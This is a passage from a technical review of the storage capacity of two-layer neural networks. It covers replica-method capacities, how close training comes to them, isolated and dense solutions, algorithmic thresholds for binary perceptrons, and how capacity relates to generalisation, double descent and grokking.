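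| Activation | Degree-2 share ρ | Load at which q = 0 becomes unstable | Actual transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 1 | 0.785 | Gradual, at 0.785 |
| ReLU | 0.876 | 0.897 | Gradual, at 0.897 |
| erf(x) + 0.05x² | 0.11 | 7.091 | Abrupt, at 3.572 |
| erf | 0 | Never | Abrupt, at 4.142 |

A nonzero average of g″ is thus necessary but not sufficient for a gradual transition. Nishiyama and Ohzeki constructed the third example to show this. Its small quadratic term would eventually make q = 0 unstable, but a second minimum becomes the lowest long before that happens.

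Replica symmetry breaks together with permutation symmetry. For ReLU and the quadratic, the solution that assumes a single overlap becomes unstable at the same load at which q becomes positive. For erf, the solution with q > 0 is unstable from the load at which it first appears. The value 4.142 comes from comparing this unstable solution with the stable one at q = 0, so a calculation that allows for clusters might give a different value.

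The transition occurs at about a quarter of the one-step capacity for ReLU and quadratic activations, but at 99% of it for erf. At almost every load an erf network can store, two typical solutions are therefore unrelated, and each new pattern halves the volume of solutions.

### The parallel with learning from a teacher

A similar transition, called specialisation, occurs in the teacher–student setting when both networks have the same architecture. With few examples, each hidden unit of the student resembles all of the teacher's units equally, but with more examples it comes to match one in particular. Nishiyama and Ohzeki point out that specialisation, like the breaking of permutation symmetry, is gradual for ReLU and abrupt for erf.

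Afanah and Rosenow (2026), in *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*, calculated the onset for ReLU by the replica method, assuming replica symmetry. Their student sees the teacher's real-valued output instead of its sign, and all output weights are +1. The student specialises at a load of

2π/β + (π − 2)/2,

where β is the inverse training temperature, so a large β means little random noise in training. Without noise, the load is about 0.571. Multiplying it by π/2 gives 0.897, the storage value for ReLU. Both thresholds contain the ratio (σ² − m²)/a², and storage has the additional factor π/2 because a sign constrains the weights less than an exact value does.

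The linear part plays a similar role in both problems. Afanah and Rosenow find that below the transition, the student's error stays at ¼ − 1/(2π), which equals the variance σ² − m² of ReLU's nonlinear part. The student has by then reproduced only the sum of the teacher's weight vectors, and therefore the teacher's linear part. In the storage problem there is no linear rule to learn, so the linear part cancels instead.

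*Statistical physics and practical training of soft-committee machines* found that sigmoidal units specialise abruptly. Because the change is abrupt, the network can stay in an unspecialised state even when a specialised one would fit better.

### Hidden layers as wide as the input

The capacities above were calculated for N much larger than K. In practice, the two are often comparable, and the results of Nishiyama and Ohzeki's training runs with erf varied with the ratio N/K.

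The quadratic activation shows why the ratio matters. Its output depends on the weights only through a symmetric N × N matrix:

s ∝ xᵀMx, with M = v_1 w_1w_1ᵀ + … + v_K w_Kw_Kᵀ.

Such a matrix has N(N + 1)/2 independent entries, however many hidden units there are. When K = N, the network has N² weights but only about N²/2 independent parameters, because many sets of weight vectors give the same M. Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026) note in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* that rotating the weight vectors into one another leaves the output unchanged when the output weights are equal. For K up to N, roughly K/(2N) of the weights are redundant, which is 5% at K = N/10 and half at K = N.

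Cover's count turns this into a bound on capacity. The label is the sign of a linear function of the N(N + 1)/2 products x_i x_j, so the network is a perceptron with these products as its inputs. It cannot store more than about N² random patterns, which limits the load to

α_c ≤ N/K.

At K = N, the capacity is at most 1, far below the replica value of 3.375. The replica value exceeds the upper bound whenever K is greater than about 0.3N, so it must be wrong above that width and may be wrong below it.

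The bound is exact for very wide quadratic networks. Erba, Troiani and colleagues (2025), in *The Nuclear Route*, show that a network with at least N output weights of each sign can represent any symmetric matrix M. When K is at least 2N, the network can therefore fit any patterns that the perceptron on products can, and it stores about N² of them. Adding more units does not increase this number, so the number of patterns stored per weight falls.

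If all output weights are +1, M also cannot have negative eigenvalues. Erba and colleagues consider networks with at least N hidden units that must reproduce real-valued outputs exactly. With random target values, the limit is N²/4 patterns, half of the roughly N²/2 that counting parameters would allow. Martin and colleagues find the same limit for every width above N/2. Only about half of the eigenvalues of a large random symmetric matrix are positive, so N/2 units are enough to represent the part of the matrix that the network can use.

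The number N²/4 also appears in the problem of how many random points in N dimensions an ellipsoid centred at the origin can pass through. An ellipsoid corresponds to a matrix with positive eigenvalues, and each point adds one linear equation for the matrix entries. *Fitting an ellipsoid to a quadratic number of random points* (2023) explains that counting parameters rules out more than N(N + 1)/2 points, but the conjectured limit is N²/4. *Randomstrasse101* (2025), a collection of open problems, describes a proof that above N²/4 no ellipsoid whose matrix has bounded eigenvalues fits the points, even approximately. The case of unbounded eigenvalues remained open.

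This collapse to a fixed number of parameters occurs only for activations such as the quadratic. Madden and Thrampoulidis (2023), in *Memory capacity of two layer neural networks with smooth activations*, proved that a two-layer network can store at least NK/2 patterns in general position for nearly every activation used in practice, including sigmoids and ReLU. For the activation xᵏ, their proof requires at least as many different products of k inputs as there are patterns. For k = 2, this limits the proof to N(N + 1)/2 patterns, a limit that does not apply to sigmoids. Their network also has adjustable output weights, but these are a small share of the weights, so a load of about ½ is possible even when K is comparable to N or larger. This result is a guarantee for almost all data sets, so the capacity for typical random labels may be several times higher.

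Most recent calculations at comparable widths use labels generated by a teacher network instead of random labels. In *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) developed an approximate theory for any activation when K is proportional to N and the number of examples to N². They again find specialisation. An abrupt transition separates it from a phase in which the student learns only certain nonlinear combinations of the teacher's weights. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) extends the analysis to several hidden layers and reports that specialisation spreads from the first layers to the deeper ones.

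*Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) studies a problem closer to storage, in which a two-layer linear network stores p associations between random vectors and each input must score higher with its own output than with the p − 1 others. The largest p grows like N²/log p, because each added association also adds a competitor for the others. The paper proves a sharp threshold when the hidden layer is a fixed fraction of the input width, but only for a version of the problem in which the associations do not share competitors. For ReLU and erf networks with random labels, the main evidence about capacity when K is comparable to N is still the proved lower bound of about ½ and the replica values for K much smaller than N.

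## How many patterns training actually stores

A storage capacity is the load up to which suitable weights exist, whether or not any practical algorithm can find them. The perceptron learning algorithm finds a solution whenever there is one, so it can train a perceptron at zero margin up to its capacity. No algorithm is guaranteed to do this for two-layer networks. In published experiments with random patterns, training has either reached the calculated capacity or fallen short of it, in one case by about a third.

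### What an experiment can test

Training experiments can refute a predicted capacity but cannot confirm it. Suppose a calculation gives a capacity of 2.66 patterns per weight. If training then stores 3 patterns per weight in a large network, the calculation is wrong, because solutions exist at a load where it predicts none. If training stops finding solutions at 2.4, either there are none or the algorithm has missed them, and the experiment doesn't show which. So Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan describe their own training runs as a failed attempt to falsify their theory.

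Fitting slightly more patterns than predicted would not refute the predicted capacity, because in a finite network the chance of success falls gradually as the load increases. By Cover's count, a perceptron with 1,000 inputs can still fit about one random labelling in ten at a load of 2.06, slightly above its theoretical capacity of 2. Experiments of this size are therefore too coarse to distinguish a capacity of 2.664 from one of 2.650 for the treelike ReLU network.

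Successful training also shows that solutions exist at that load, at least for the data sets and network sizes tested. This is useful because the proved lower bounds on capacity are weak.

### Treelike networks

Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan trained treelike networks with 1,000 inputs and 10, 50, 100 or 200 hidden units, using ReLU, erf and quadratic activations. They minimised the hinge loss, which is zero for a pattern that clears a chosen margin and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall. They used Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. At each load, they used ten random data sets and allowed at most 5,000 passes through the data. Each combination of width and activation took five to seven days on a graphics processor.

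No network reached its one-step capacity. The erf network with 50 hidden units came closest. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan think the limit on epochs was the main obstacle. The widest networks are also a less direct test of the theory, because each of their 200 hidden units has only five inputs, while the calculation assumes many.

Annesi and colleagues checked whether the shortfall in ReLU networks comes from their limited size. They trained treelike networks with 100 hidden units and 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 inputs, using plain gradient descent for up to 100,000 epochs. They used the cross-entropy loss, a smooth function that keeps falling as a pattern moves further onto the correct side. As the number of inputs grew, the probability of success dropped more abruptly with load, but the drop stayed clearly below the capacity of 2.65. If limited size explained the shortfall, the drop would have sharpened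 around 2.65. The result could still depend on the time limit, which was the same for all three sizes.

Such experiments also have to control the lengths of the weight vectors, which the theory fixes but gradient descent does not. Longer weight vectors raise the capacity of an erf network, and in a ReLU network lengthening one unit's weight vector has the same effect as increasing its output weight. Annesi and colleagues tried rescaling the weights either after every step or only when counting errors. Rescaling after every step worked better for the treelike network.

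### Sign networks

Gradient descent cannot train sign units because a step function has zero slope everywhere except at the jump. The usual alternative is least-action learning. When the majority vote on a pattern is wrong, this method applies the perceptron learning rule only to the wrong-voting unit whose weighted sum is closest to zero, because that unit's vote needs the smallest correction.

In 1992 Engel and his co-authors tried a variant of this method on networks with three, five and seven hidden units. It stored about two patterns per weight at each width, although the theory predicted that capacity would grow with width. In 2020 Baldassi, Pittorino and Zecchina showed that a version processing patterns in batches gets close to the one-step estimate of about 3 patterns per weight for three hidden units.

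Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan ran the batch version on wider networks. They used 990 inputs, which divide evenly among 3, 5, 9, 15, 33 or 99 hidden units, and allowed up to 100,000 epochs. The runs took more than two weeks on 32 processor cores. Training stalled near a load of 3 at every width.

This is about as much as theory allows for three hidden units, but probably far below capacity for 99. The asymptotic law gives a capacity of about 11 for 99 units, though it is only a rough guide at this width. The largest relative change that one unit can make to the total s shrinks like 1/K as the network widens, which slows learning and may partly explain the shortfall.

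Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan again attribute the ceiling to the limit on epochs. But they also found that the number of epochs needed grows faster than exponentially as the load approaches 3. This suggests that even much more computation would raise the ceiling only slightly.

### Fully connected networks

Nishiyama and Ohzeki trained fully connected ReLU and erf networks with about 10,000 weights. They varied the ratio N/K from 0.5 to 50 and raised the load from 0.2 to 4.8 in steps of 0.2, with ten random data sets for each setting. They used Adam and the hinge loss at zero margin, and stopped when the loss fell below 0.00001 or after 5,000 epochs.

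With ReLU, the final loss rose abruptly at a load of about 2.5 for every ratio N/K, below the one-step capacity of 3.812. With erf, the results varied with N/K. At N/K = 50, the ratio closest to the theory's assumption of many more inputs than hidden units, training failed at a load of about 3.8, below the one-step capacity of 4.186. Erf networks thus stored more than ReLU networks, as the theory predicts. But at this ratio, a network with 10,000 weights has about 700 inputs and only 14 hidden units, while the theory assumes an infinitely wide hidden layer.

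The ReLU result also helps show what happens when the hidden layer is as wide as the input, which the replica calculation leaves open. At N/K = 0.5, a network with about 71 inputs and 141 hidden units still stored more than two patterns per weight, several times the proved lower bound of about ½. These networks are small, so this is only a rough indication of the capacity of large ones.

Nishiyama and Ohzeki also measured the overlap c between different hidden units after training. The theory predicts that (K − 1)c equals −1, which means the linear parts of the units cancel. The measured value approached −1 at high loads but was larger at low loads. They attribute the difference to finite-size effects. Another possible reason is that cancelling the linear parts brings little benefit at low load, so training can stop before they cancel.

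One proposed explanation for the training failures is replica symmetry breaking, which suggests a rugged loss function with many local minima where gradient descent can get stuck. This fits erf well, since a solution with broken symmetry first appears at a load of 3.949, close to where training fails. For ReLU, however, symmetry breaks at 0.897 and training still succeeds up to nearly three times that load, so symmetry breaking alone does not stop gradient descent.

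### Isolated solutions

The gap between how many patterns a network can store and how many training actually stores is easiest to understand when every weight is +1 or −1. Almost all solutions are then isolated, and an algorithm that gets close to a solution has no obvious sign that it is close.

A perceptron shows why. Flipping one weight changes s by 2/√N for every pattern, upwards for about half of the patterns and downwards for the others. In a typical solution, many patterns lie only just on the correct side of zero. The probability density of the label times s, just above zero, is at least √(2/π), or about 0.8. A flip therefore breaks at least

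αN · 0.8 · (2/√N) · ½ = 0.8α√N

patterns on average. If the patterns behave independently, the chance that a flip breaks none of them is at most about e^(−0.8α√N). The table gives the resulting estimates at a load of 0.4.

| Weights N | Patterns broken by one flip, at least | Expected number of harmless flips, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 32 | 10^−10 |

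Flipping several weights at once isn't much more likely to produce another solution. If d weights flip, the number of patterns the network no longer fits grows like √(dN), while the logarithm of the number of ways to choose the d weights grows like d ln(N/d). The number of choices can offset the broken patterns only when d is proportional to N, so the nearest other solution typically differs in a fixed fraction of the weights.

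Typical solutions of wide treelike networks are isolated too. To show this, Baldassi and colleagues picked a typical solution and used the replica method to calculate the logarithm of the number of other solutions at each distance from it. Below a certain distance this logarithm is negative, so there are typically no other solutions that close. This minimum distance grows with the load.

With continuous weights, a solution can usually change slightly and still fit every pattern, so solutions are less isolated. But at a load of 1, Baldassi and colleagues found a minimum distance between typical solutions, which was smaller for ReLU than for sign units.

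### Rare dense regions

The argument above that solutions are isolated applies only to typical solutions. If all solutions were isolated, the success of simple algorithms would be hard to explain. When a solution classifies every pattern with a small positive margin, flipping any one weight gives another solution. Such solutions can form large connected regions, but they are too small a share of all solutions to affect the Gardner volume.

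Baldassi and colleagues looked for these regions by counting groups of y solutions that all lie at a given distance from one another. A large y favours solutions with many neighbours. The count reuses the formulas for one step of replica symmetry breaking, but they chose the overlap q₁ within a group themselves and made the group size, written m in those formulas, large.

For q₁ close to 1, the logarithm of the count was almost the same as with no patterns. So in some regions, nearly every small change to the weights gives another solution. At low load, these regions are denser with ReLU units than with sign units, for both binary and continuous weights. At higher loads, they are denser with sign units. Baldassi and colleagues attribute this reversal to the lower capacity of ReLU networks, whose dense regions should disappear at a smaller load.

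The prediction was tested on networks with binary weights, about 1,000 inputs and either 32 ReLU or 33 sign units, at a load of 0.4. Twenty copies of each network searched for solutions by simulated annealing, a random search that gradually stops accepting changes that add errors. An attraction between the copies kept them at an average overlap of 0.85, which steered them towards dense regions. In the solutions they found, the values of s were centred away from zero, in close agreement with the theory, whereas zero is the most common value in typical solutions.

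The researchers then flipped a random fraction of the inputs in each stored pattern and checked whether the network still gave the right label. ReLU networks made fewer mistakes than sign networks. The weight setting at the centre of the twenty copies was also more robust than the individual copies, as expected for the middle of a dense region. In preliminary tests, fully connected networks behaved similarly.

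This experiment shows that dense regions exist and that a search designed for them can reach them, but not that ordinary training ends up there. Annesi and colleagues cite earlier work in which the cross-entropy loss favoured solutions in dense regions. They also note that, in networks with binary weights, the point where these regions disappear is a plausible estimate of where algorithms fail, but with continuous weights, simple algorithms easily exceed the threshold that the same method predicts.

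### Algorithmic thresholds for binary weights

For the perceptron with weights of +1 and −1, solutions exist up to a load of about 0.833. *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* (2026) proves that typical solutions are isolated at every positive load and every margin.

In *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions*, Li and Schoenbach (2026) studied algorithms that see one input's values across all the patterns and must fix the sign of that input's weight before seeing the next input. They proved that the probability of such an algorithm returning an isolated solution tends to zero as N grows, however long the algorithm runs.

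The proof considers the point at which the algorithm has fixed all but the last few weights. If two ways of setting those weights both gave solutions, the solutions would differ in only a few weights, so neither would be isolated. At most one setting can therefore give an isolated solution, and to find it the algorithm has to choose every remaining sign correctly without access to the later inputs. Li and Schoenbach show that this almost never happens. Their result holds even for a weak form of isolation, in which no other solution lies within slightly more than (log N)⁴ sign flips.

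Yet Li and Schoenbach report that an online algorithm by Jo and Lee finds solutions at every load below 0.327, and that no online algorithm can succeed above 0.367. The solutions found by Jo and Lee's algorithm must therefore be among the rare ones that are not isolated.

A weaker result covers stable algorithms, whose output changes only slightly when the data change slightly. *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* (2026) proves that such algorithms return an isolated solution with probability at most about 0.84. This bound doesn't rule out a stable algorithm that succeeds four times out of five, but no one knows of one.

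Other algorithms may do better than online ones. Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026), in *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I*, study Lipschitz algorithms, whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the data. This class includes many gradient methods and message-passing algorithms, which repeatedly multiply the current estimates by the data matrix and adjust them. Huang and colleagues determine exactly how the values of s can be distributed across the patterns when such an algorithm chooses the weights, and they express the answer as an optimal control problem for a random process. Li and Schoenbach expect the resulting threshold for the binary perceptron to be higher than that of Jo and Lee's method, but calculating it requires further numerical work.

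In the symmetric binary perceptron, a pattern counts as stored if s lies between −κ and κ. At κ = 1, a random weight vector stores a pattern with probability 0.683, so the average number of solutions falls below one at a load of log 2 / log(1/0.683), or about 1.82, which is also the capacity. *Ultrametric OGP* (2026) estimates the algorithmic threshold at about 1.59 to 1.60, based on a sequence of approximations that appears to converge there. If that is right, algorithms can reach almost 90% of the capacity.

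### Gaps between solutions

The "OGP" in that title stands for the overlap gap property, which is the main tool for proving that algorithms fail. A problem has this property if any two solutions are either very similar or quite different, never in between. When a stable algorithm runs at each stage of a gradual change from one data set to an unrelated one, its output also changes gradually, so its overlap with the first output falls smoothly from 1 to a low value. If no two solutions for these data sets have an overlap in some range between those values, the algorithm must fail at some stage.

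Pairs of solutions often give a weak result, so researchers also study larger groups. *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* (2026) considers groups of m solutions in which every pair has the same overlap, and finds the load above which no such groups exist for some value of the overlap. For the binary perceptron, Annesi and colleagues cite a conjectured threshold of about 0.77, not far below the capacity.

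A weaker condition, the typical overlap gap, holds if two solutions drawn at random almost never have an overlap within some range, though rare pairs might. The binary perceptron has such a gap at every positive load, but algorithms still succeed at low loads by finding atypical solutions.

If the overlaps between typical solutions fill a continuous range, with no gap, an algorithm can be guaranteed to find solutions all the way up to capacity. Ahmed El Alaoui and Mark Sellke proved this for the perceptron with continuous weights and a negative margin, whose solutions do not form a convex set. The algorithm, called incremental approximate message passing, builds up the weights in many small steps. Each step roughly corresponds to moving from a cluster of solutions to a smaller cluster inside it. If the overlaps had a gap, some of these steps would have no intermediate cluster to move to.

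Annesi and colleagues calculated where a typical gap appears in the negative-margin perceptron. They kept the margin fixed and increased the load until the calculated overlap function q(x) started to slope downwards at one end. A true overlap function cannot decrease, so the downward slope indicates a jump, and therefore a gap.

Some problems beyond this line can still be solved by making them harder, either by raising the margin or by adding random patterns, until they enter the region without a gap. Any solution of the harder problem also solves the original one. This works for part of the region with a gap, so the line is not a general limit on algorithms.

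Gradient descent does not reach capacity in this perceptron either. Annesi and colleagues tested margins of −0.5 and −1.5, allowing up to two million epochs. At both margins, the probability of success fell more sharply with load in larger networks, but the drop occurred below capacity. They conclude that gradient descent fails to reach capacity whether or not typical solutions have a gap.

The comparison is less complete for two-layer networks. In the treelike ReLU network at zero margin, replica theory gives a continuous range of overlaps above a load of 1.72, so typical solutions appear to have no overlap gap. A message-passing algorithm might therefore reach the capacity of 2.65, but El Alaoui and Sellke's theorem applies only to the perceptron. Annesi and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could store the patterns gradient descent misses.

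## What capacity says about generalisation

A network generalises if it labels new inputs correctly after training on examples. When the training set is larger than the network's storage capacity, the network cannot fit random labels. If it still fits the real labels, they must follow some rule that the network can express, and the rule should hold for new inputs too. This argument does not apply to most modern networks, because their training sets are far below capacity.

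### The classical bounds

Learning theorists make the argument exact with Rademacher complexity. Take P inputs, label them by coin flips, and let e_min be the smallest share of these labels that any setting of the weights gets wrong. For a network with outputs +1 and −1, the Rademacher complexity is

R = 1 − 2 × (average of e_min).

R is 1 if the network can fit any labels, and close to 0 if no weights do much better than guessing. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training data, every setting of the weights satisfies

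error on new inputs ≤ error on training inputs + R + √(log(1/δ)/P).

The last term vanishes for large data sets. Abbara, Aubin and colleagues (2019), in *Rademacher complexity and spin glasses*, point out that physicists had long been calculating e_min as the lowest energy of a disordered system. Below capacity e_min is zero, so R is 1 and the theorem only guarantees that the error is at most 100%. If random labels were always the worst case, the bound would be 50%, which is no better than guessing.

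Above capacity, R falls slowly, roughly as √(α_c/α). A perceptron that fits its training data is guaranteed to do better than guessing on new data only once R is below ½. The replica-symmetric formula gives a load of about 28 for this point. A calculation with one step of replica symmetry breaking lowers it to at most 21, about ten times the capacity.

Learning theory also provides a check on the replica method. Abbara and colleagues prove that the perceptron's R shrinks like 1/√α at high loads. The replica-symmetric formula gives α^(−1/3), so it must be wrong at high loads. One-step replica symmetry breaking gives the right power.

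The VC dimension V leads to a similar guarantee, because R is at most a constant times √(V/P). It is tied to capacity by Sauer's lemma, which limits the number of labellings of P inputs that a network can produce to

C(P, 0) + C(P, 1) + … + C(P, V).

When P is larger than 2V by a fixed proportion, this is a vanishing share of all 2^P labellings in a large network, for the same reason as in Cover's count. A network therefore cannot store more than about 2V random patterns, and

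α_c ≤ 2 × (VC dimension per weight).

The perceptron reaches this limit of twice the VC dimension, since its VC dimension is N and it can store 2N random patterns. For other networks, half the capacity is a lower bound on the VC dimension. If a wide treelike ReLU network stores 2.65 patterns per weight, its VC dimension is at least 1.3 times the number of weights. An activation function that raises capacity can therefore also increase the amount of data needed for a useful VC bound.

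### Learning from a teacher below capacity

The teacher–student setting shows how far these bounds can be from the actual error. A perceptron with random weights, the teacher, labels P random inputs, and the student is drawn at random from all the weight vectors that reproduce these labels. R does not depend on how the labels arose, so it is still 1 below load 2.

The student nevertheless resembles the teacher. In a large network, their overlap q satisfies

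q/√(1 − q) = (α/π) ∫ e^(−qt²/2) / H(√q t) dγ(t),

with H and dγ as in Gardner's formula. Two perceptrons with overlap q disagree on a share arccos(q)/π of random inputs. At load 1, half the capacity, q is about 0.49 and the student mislabels 34% of new inputs. A majority vote over all possible students does better, with an error of 25%, which is the lowest achievable without knowing more about the teacher.

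| Load | Error of a typical student | Lowest achievable error | Rademacher bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% | 32% | 100% |
| 1 | 34% | 25% | 100% |
| 2 | 24% | 17% | 100% |
| 21 | 3% | 2% | At most 50% |

The student's error does not change abruptly at load 2. Abbara and colleagues plot the same comparison, but their curve shows one minus the average product of the two labels, which is twice the error rate. They note that mathematicians have since proved the overlap formula.

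A bound that ignores the labels could not do much better, because it must also hold when the labels are random. A student below load 2 would still fit all the random labels, but it would be wrong on half of all new inputs. When a teacher provides the labels, each example rules out the students that disagree with the teacher on it, so the remaining students agree with the teacher more often.

The gap can be even wider in two-layer networks. Abbara and colleagues compare the capacity of fully connected sign networks with the student's error. The capacity grows like √(ln K) patterns per weight, while the error falls in inverse proportion to the load once there are many more examples than weights. An extremely wide network therefore has a range of loads at which R is still 1 but the student makes few mistakes.

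### The random-label experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues made this problem hard to ignore for practical networks in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They trained several image-recognition networks on CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, then replaced every label with a random one and trained again with the same settings. The table gives their results without weight decay or data augmentation, two common ways of discouraging memorisation.

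| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 100% | 9.8% | 85.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 99.8% | 9.9% | 76.1% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1.74 million | 100% | 10.5% | 52.4% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1.21 million | 99.3% | 10.6% | 50.5% |

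Random labels increased training time by only a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images of pure noise. On ImageNet, a larger network reached 95.2% training accuracy on about a million random labels from 1,000 classes.

The networks' Rademacher complexity must therefore be close to 1, which makes the bound useless for them. Adding weight decay and data augmentation raised the small Inception network's test accuracy by only about three percentage points, so these could not be the main reason it generalised. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) restates the problem by noting that networks able to express only simple rules would have had a high training error on random labels. The error was not high, so the networks generalise without being restricted to simple rules.

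Capacity theory makes part of this result less surprising. The 50,000 random labels carry about 166,000 bits, or 0.14 bits per weight in the network with one hidden layer. The calculated capacity of a wide fully connected ReLU network is more than twenty times higher. The networks differ in many details, but the margin is so large that weights fitting the labels were likely to exist. The more informative result is that ordinary training found them so easily.

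*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) reports that follow-up studies found deep networks tend to learn simple patterns before they memorise noise. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that when networks were trained with some labels randomised, a classifier using their hidden-layer outputs tended to predict the labels of test images significantly better than the networks themselves did. The hidden layers had evidently kept useful information about the images that the final outputs did not reflect.

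Attri and Guth found that independently trained networks that had memorised random labels disagreed on new images. This rules out one weaker form of generalisation, in which every network gives a new image the label of the closest training image, using the same measure of closeness. Networks that shared this rule would agree on new images even when the labels were random.

### Overparameterised compared with what?

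Capacity is a better measure of whether a network is overparameterised than the common criterion of having more weights than training examples. A fully connected linear network with 100 hidden units has 100N weights but can store only 2N random patterns. With 10N examples, it has ten times as many weights as examples and still cannot fit arbitrary labels. A fully connected ReLU network of the same size could store well over 100N patterns.

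Capacity measures only whether a network could memorise its data, not how well it handles new inputs. In the table of CIFAR10 results, the same network, with the same capacity, reaches 86% or 10% test accuracy depending on the labels.

When the labels follow a rule that the network can express easily, fitting them already excludes many bad solutions. This is one possible reason for good generalisation below capacity. The students in the teacher–student table are typical solutions, drawn without any preference, and they also generalise. *Deep lifts* (2026), whose subtitle is "Neural networks can generalize even with the dumbest optimizer", also replaces training with a uniform random draw from a set of weight settings. Another possible reason is that training favours unusual solutions, such as those in the rare dense regions found by Baldassi and colleagues, described in the section on training.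 The choice of solution can matter a great deal, as the difference between 34% and 25% at load 1 shows.

### Double descent

Classical theory predicts that as a model grows, its test error first falls, then rises when the model begins to fit noise. In many experiments, the error falls again as the model grows further, a pattern called double descent. The error peaks near the interpolation threshold, where the model can only just fit its training data. The same peak can appear when the model's size stays fixed and the data set grows.

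Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Suppose that N weights have to reproduce P real-valued targets, which come from a linear rule with variance 1 plus noise of variance ν. We choose the weights by least squares, and take the shortest weight vector if several fit exactly. For large N and Gaussian inputs, the average squared difference between the prediction and the true rule is

(1 − α) + να/(1 − α) for α < 1, and

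ν/(α − 1) for α > 1.

| Load P/N | Squared error for ν = 0.25 |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 2.35 |
| 1.1 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.08 |

Near load 1, the fitted model does worse than predicting zero for every input, which would give an error of 1. At this load there are about as many equations as unknowns. The training inputs hardly vary in some directions, and fitting the noise requires very large weights in those directions, which distort predictions for new inputs. At lower loads, many weight vectors fit the training data, and the shortest one avoids such large weights. At higher loads, the model can no longer fit the noise and averages it out.

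This peak is at load 1, although the same linear model, used as a perceptron, can fit random labels up to load 2. The thresholds differ because fitting a real-valued target exactly uses up one weight, while fitting a label only requires the output to have the correct sign.

The labels shift the threshold too. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, study data in which a teacher perceptron labels most inputs (the rules) and a coin flip labels a share ε of them (the facts). A perceptron's solutions to this problem form a convex set, so Gordon's comparison gives the exact load up to which it can fit everything:

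1/α = smallest value, over t ≥ 0, of the average of [max(0, z − tη|u|)]².

Here z and u are independent standard Gaussians, and u is the teacher's weighted sum. The variable η is +1 if the label agrees with the teacher and −1 otherwise. The number t measures how strongly the student's weights point along the teacher's.

| Share of random labels ε | Load up to which a perceptron fits all labels |
|---|---|
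| 100% | 2 |
| 50% | 2.25 |
| 10% | 3.8 |
| 1% | 8.5 |
| 0% | No limit |

When every label is random, aligning with the teacher doesn't help, so the best t is zero and the formula gives Gardner's value. If only 1% of the labels are random, the threshold is more than four times the storage capacity.

The training algorithm also matters, because the peak should appear where training stops fitting the data, even if solutions still exist. Nishiyama and Ohzeki trained fully connected ReLU networks on random labels, and training stopped fitting the data near a load of 2.5, well below the calculated capacity of 3.8.

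Morris and colleagues found a close match between capacity and double descent in language models. When they trained models on data sets of different sizes, both random bit strings and ordinary text, test performance worsened as the information in the training set approached the model's capacity in bits, then improved rapidly once it exceeded that capacity. They suggest that a model which can no longer store each example separately has to share information between examples, and that this sharing produces generalisation. The match may be so close because they measured capacity by training models on random data, so their values already include the limits of the training algorithm.

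However, a network does not always have to fill its memory before it learns a rule. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to divide numbers modulo a prime. Such models sometimes "grok", meaning they memorise the training examples first and learn the rule much later. Models with estimated capacities well above the size of the training data still learned the rule immediately, so having enough capacity to memorise the data was not sufficient for grokking.

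Song and Ye explain this as a race. They measured how long each model took to memorise random labels carrying as much information as the real training set. If f is the share of the model's capacity that these labels would fill, the time was about

12 × e^(11.1f) training epochs,

which is 15 epochs at f = 0.02 and about 3,100 at f = 0.5. Measurements from data sets of different sizes fell roughly on this one curve. Larger models have a smaller f and therefore memorise faster. Consistent grokking began near the model size at which memorising overtook learning the rule, although the two sizes differed by a systematic offset. Capacity is useful in this experiment because it predicts how fast a model memorises, even though it does not determine whether the model does so.

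### Rules and exceptions

Memorisation is sometimes part of the task. A model of English has to learn that the past tense usually ends in "-ed" and memorise that "go" becomes "went". Farné and colleagues therefore judge a network by its errors on both new inputs and the random facts it was trained on. They study linear models, networks whose first layer is random and fixed, and kernel regression, the infinitely wide limit of such networks.

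The Hermite components of the activation function explain how one model can both memorise and generalise. Kernel regression predicts a label from the kernel between the new input and every training input. For an activation with zero mean, the kernel is the effective overlap Q(q). Two different random inputs are nearly perpendicular, so q is of order 1/√N and only the degree-1 term m²q matters, where m is the average slope of g. For an input compared with itself, q is 1 and the kernel is σ². The degree-1 term contributes m² of this, and the remaining σ² − m² comes from the nonlinear components and affects only that input.

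The linear part can thus learn the teacher's rule, while the nonlinear part stores exceptions one at a time, with almost no effect on new inputs. With the squared loss, the predictions for new inputs are those of a linear model with a penalty on long weight vectors of strength

(λ + σ² − m²)/m²,

where λ is the penalty used in the kernel regression itself. Recalling every fact requires λ to go to zero, which leaves a penalty fixed by the activation: 0.09 for erf, 0.36 for ReLU and 0.57 for the sign function. For the quadratic m is zero, so it stores facts but cannot learn a linear rule at all in this regime.

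The penalty that works best for new inputs depends on the load and the share of facts. An activation whose fixed penalty matches it can recall every fact and still predict as well as possible. With other activations, the two goals conflict. Farné and colleagues likewise find that many kernels reach the best possible generalisation after λ is tuned, but far fewer do so while also recalling all the facts. In a version of the task based on CIFAR10, deep networks that learned their own features largely avoided the conflict.

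### Bits per weight in language models

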